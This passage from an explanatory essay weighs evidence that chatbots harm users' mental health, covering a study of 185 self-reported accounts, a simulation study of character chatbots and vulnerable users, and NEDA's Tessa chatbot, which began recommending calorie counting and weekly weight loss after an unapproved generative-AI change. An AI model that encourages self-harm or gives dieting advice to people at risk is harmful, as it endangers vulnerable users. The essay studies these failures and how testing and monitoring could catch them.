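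The content of a conversation can be much stronger evidence. If a transcript shows a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm himself, the reply was dangerous and the developer should fix the problem, however many other people use the chatbot. The number of users matters for estimating how often this happens and whether chatbots do more harm than good.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* analyses 185 accounts from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed someone's mental health. The participants selected themselves, and the researchers say their study can't establish how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. They present the accounts as early safety signals to help clinicians recognise problems and developers design better tests.

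*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a study in which 34.4% of conversations between popular character-based chatbots and simulated vulnerable users led to a measurable decline in the users' mental health. Because the study used simulations, researchers could count all the conversations, including the harmless ones. But real people, unlike the simulated users, can close the app, talk to a friend or ignore what a chatbot tells them.

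Chung and colleagues note that all the cases they found occurred without clinical oversight. Nearly all chatbot use is unsupervised, so this would be expected whether or not supervision protects people. To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people use chatbots under supervision and how many of them come to similar harm.

### Tessa

Tessa shows that a chatbot can become unsafe after careful testing. It was originally scripted, and the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered it to the public to help prevent eating disorders. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used Tessa became less concerned about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

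In May 2023, shortly before NEDA was due to close its human helpline, an activist named Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa and posted screenshots of its advice. The chatbot had recommended that she count calories and aim to lose weight every week, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within days.

NPR, the American public radio network, reported in *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI in health* (2023) that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added generative AI to the chatbot's question-and-answer feature in 2022. Cass said its contract allowed the change, while NEDA said it had not approved it. The evidence from the trial applied to the scripted version, not to the altered chatbot the charity was now offering under the same name.

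A clinician's approval of Tessa's original script would not have prevented the dieting advice. NEDA needed a contract that required its consent to any major change, and someone to test the new version before release. Regularly reading a sample of conversations might also have revealed the advice before a member of the public did. Nobody has published how many other users received it.
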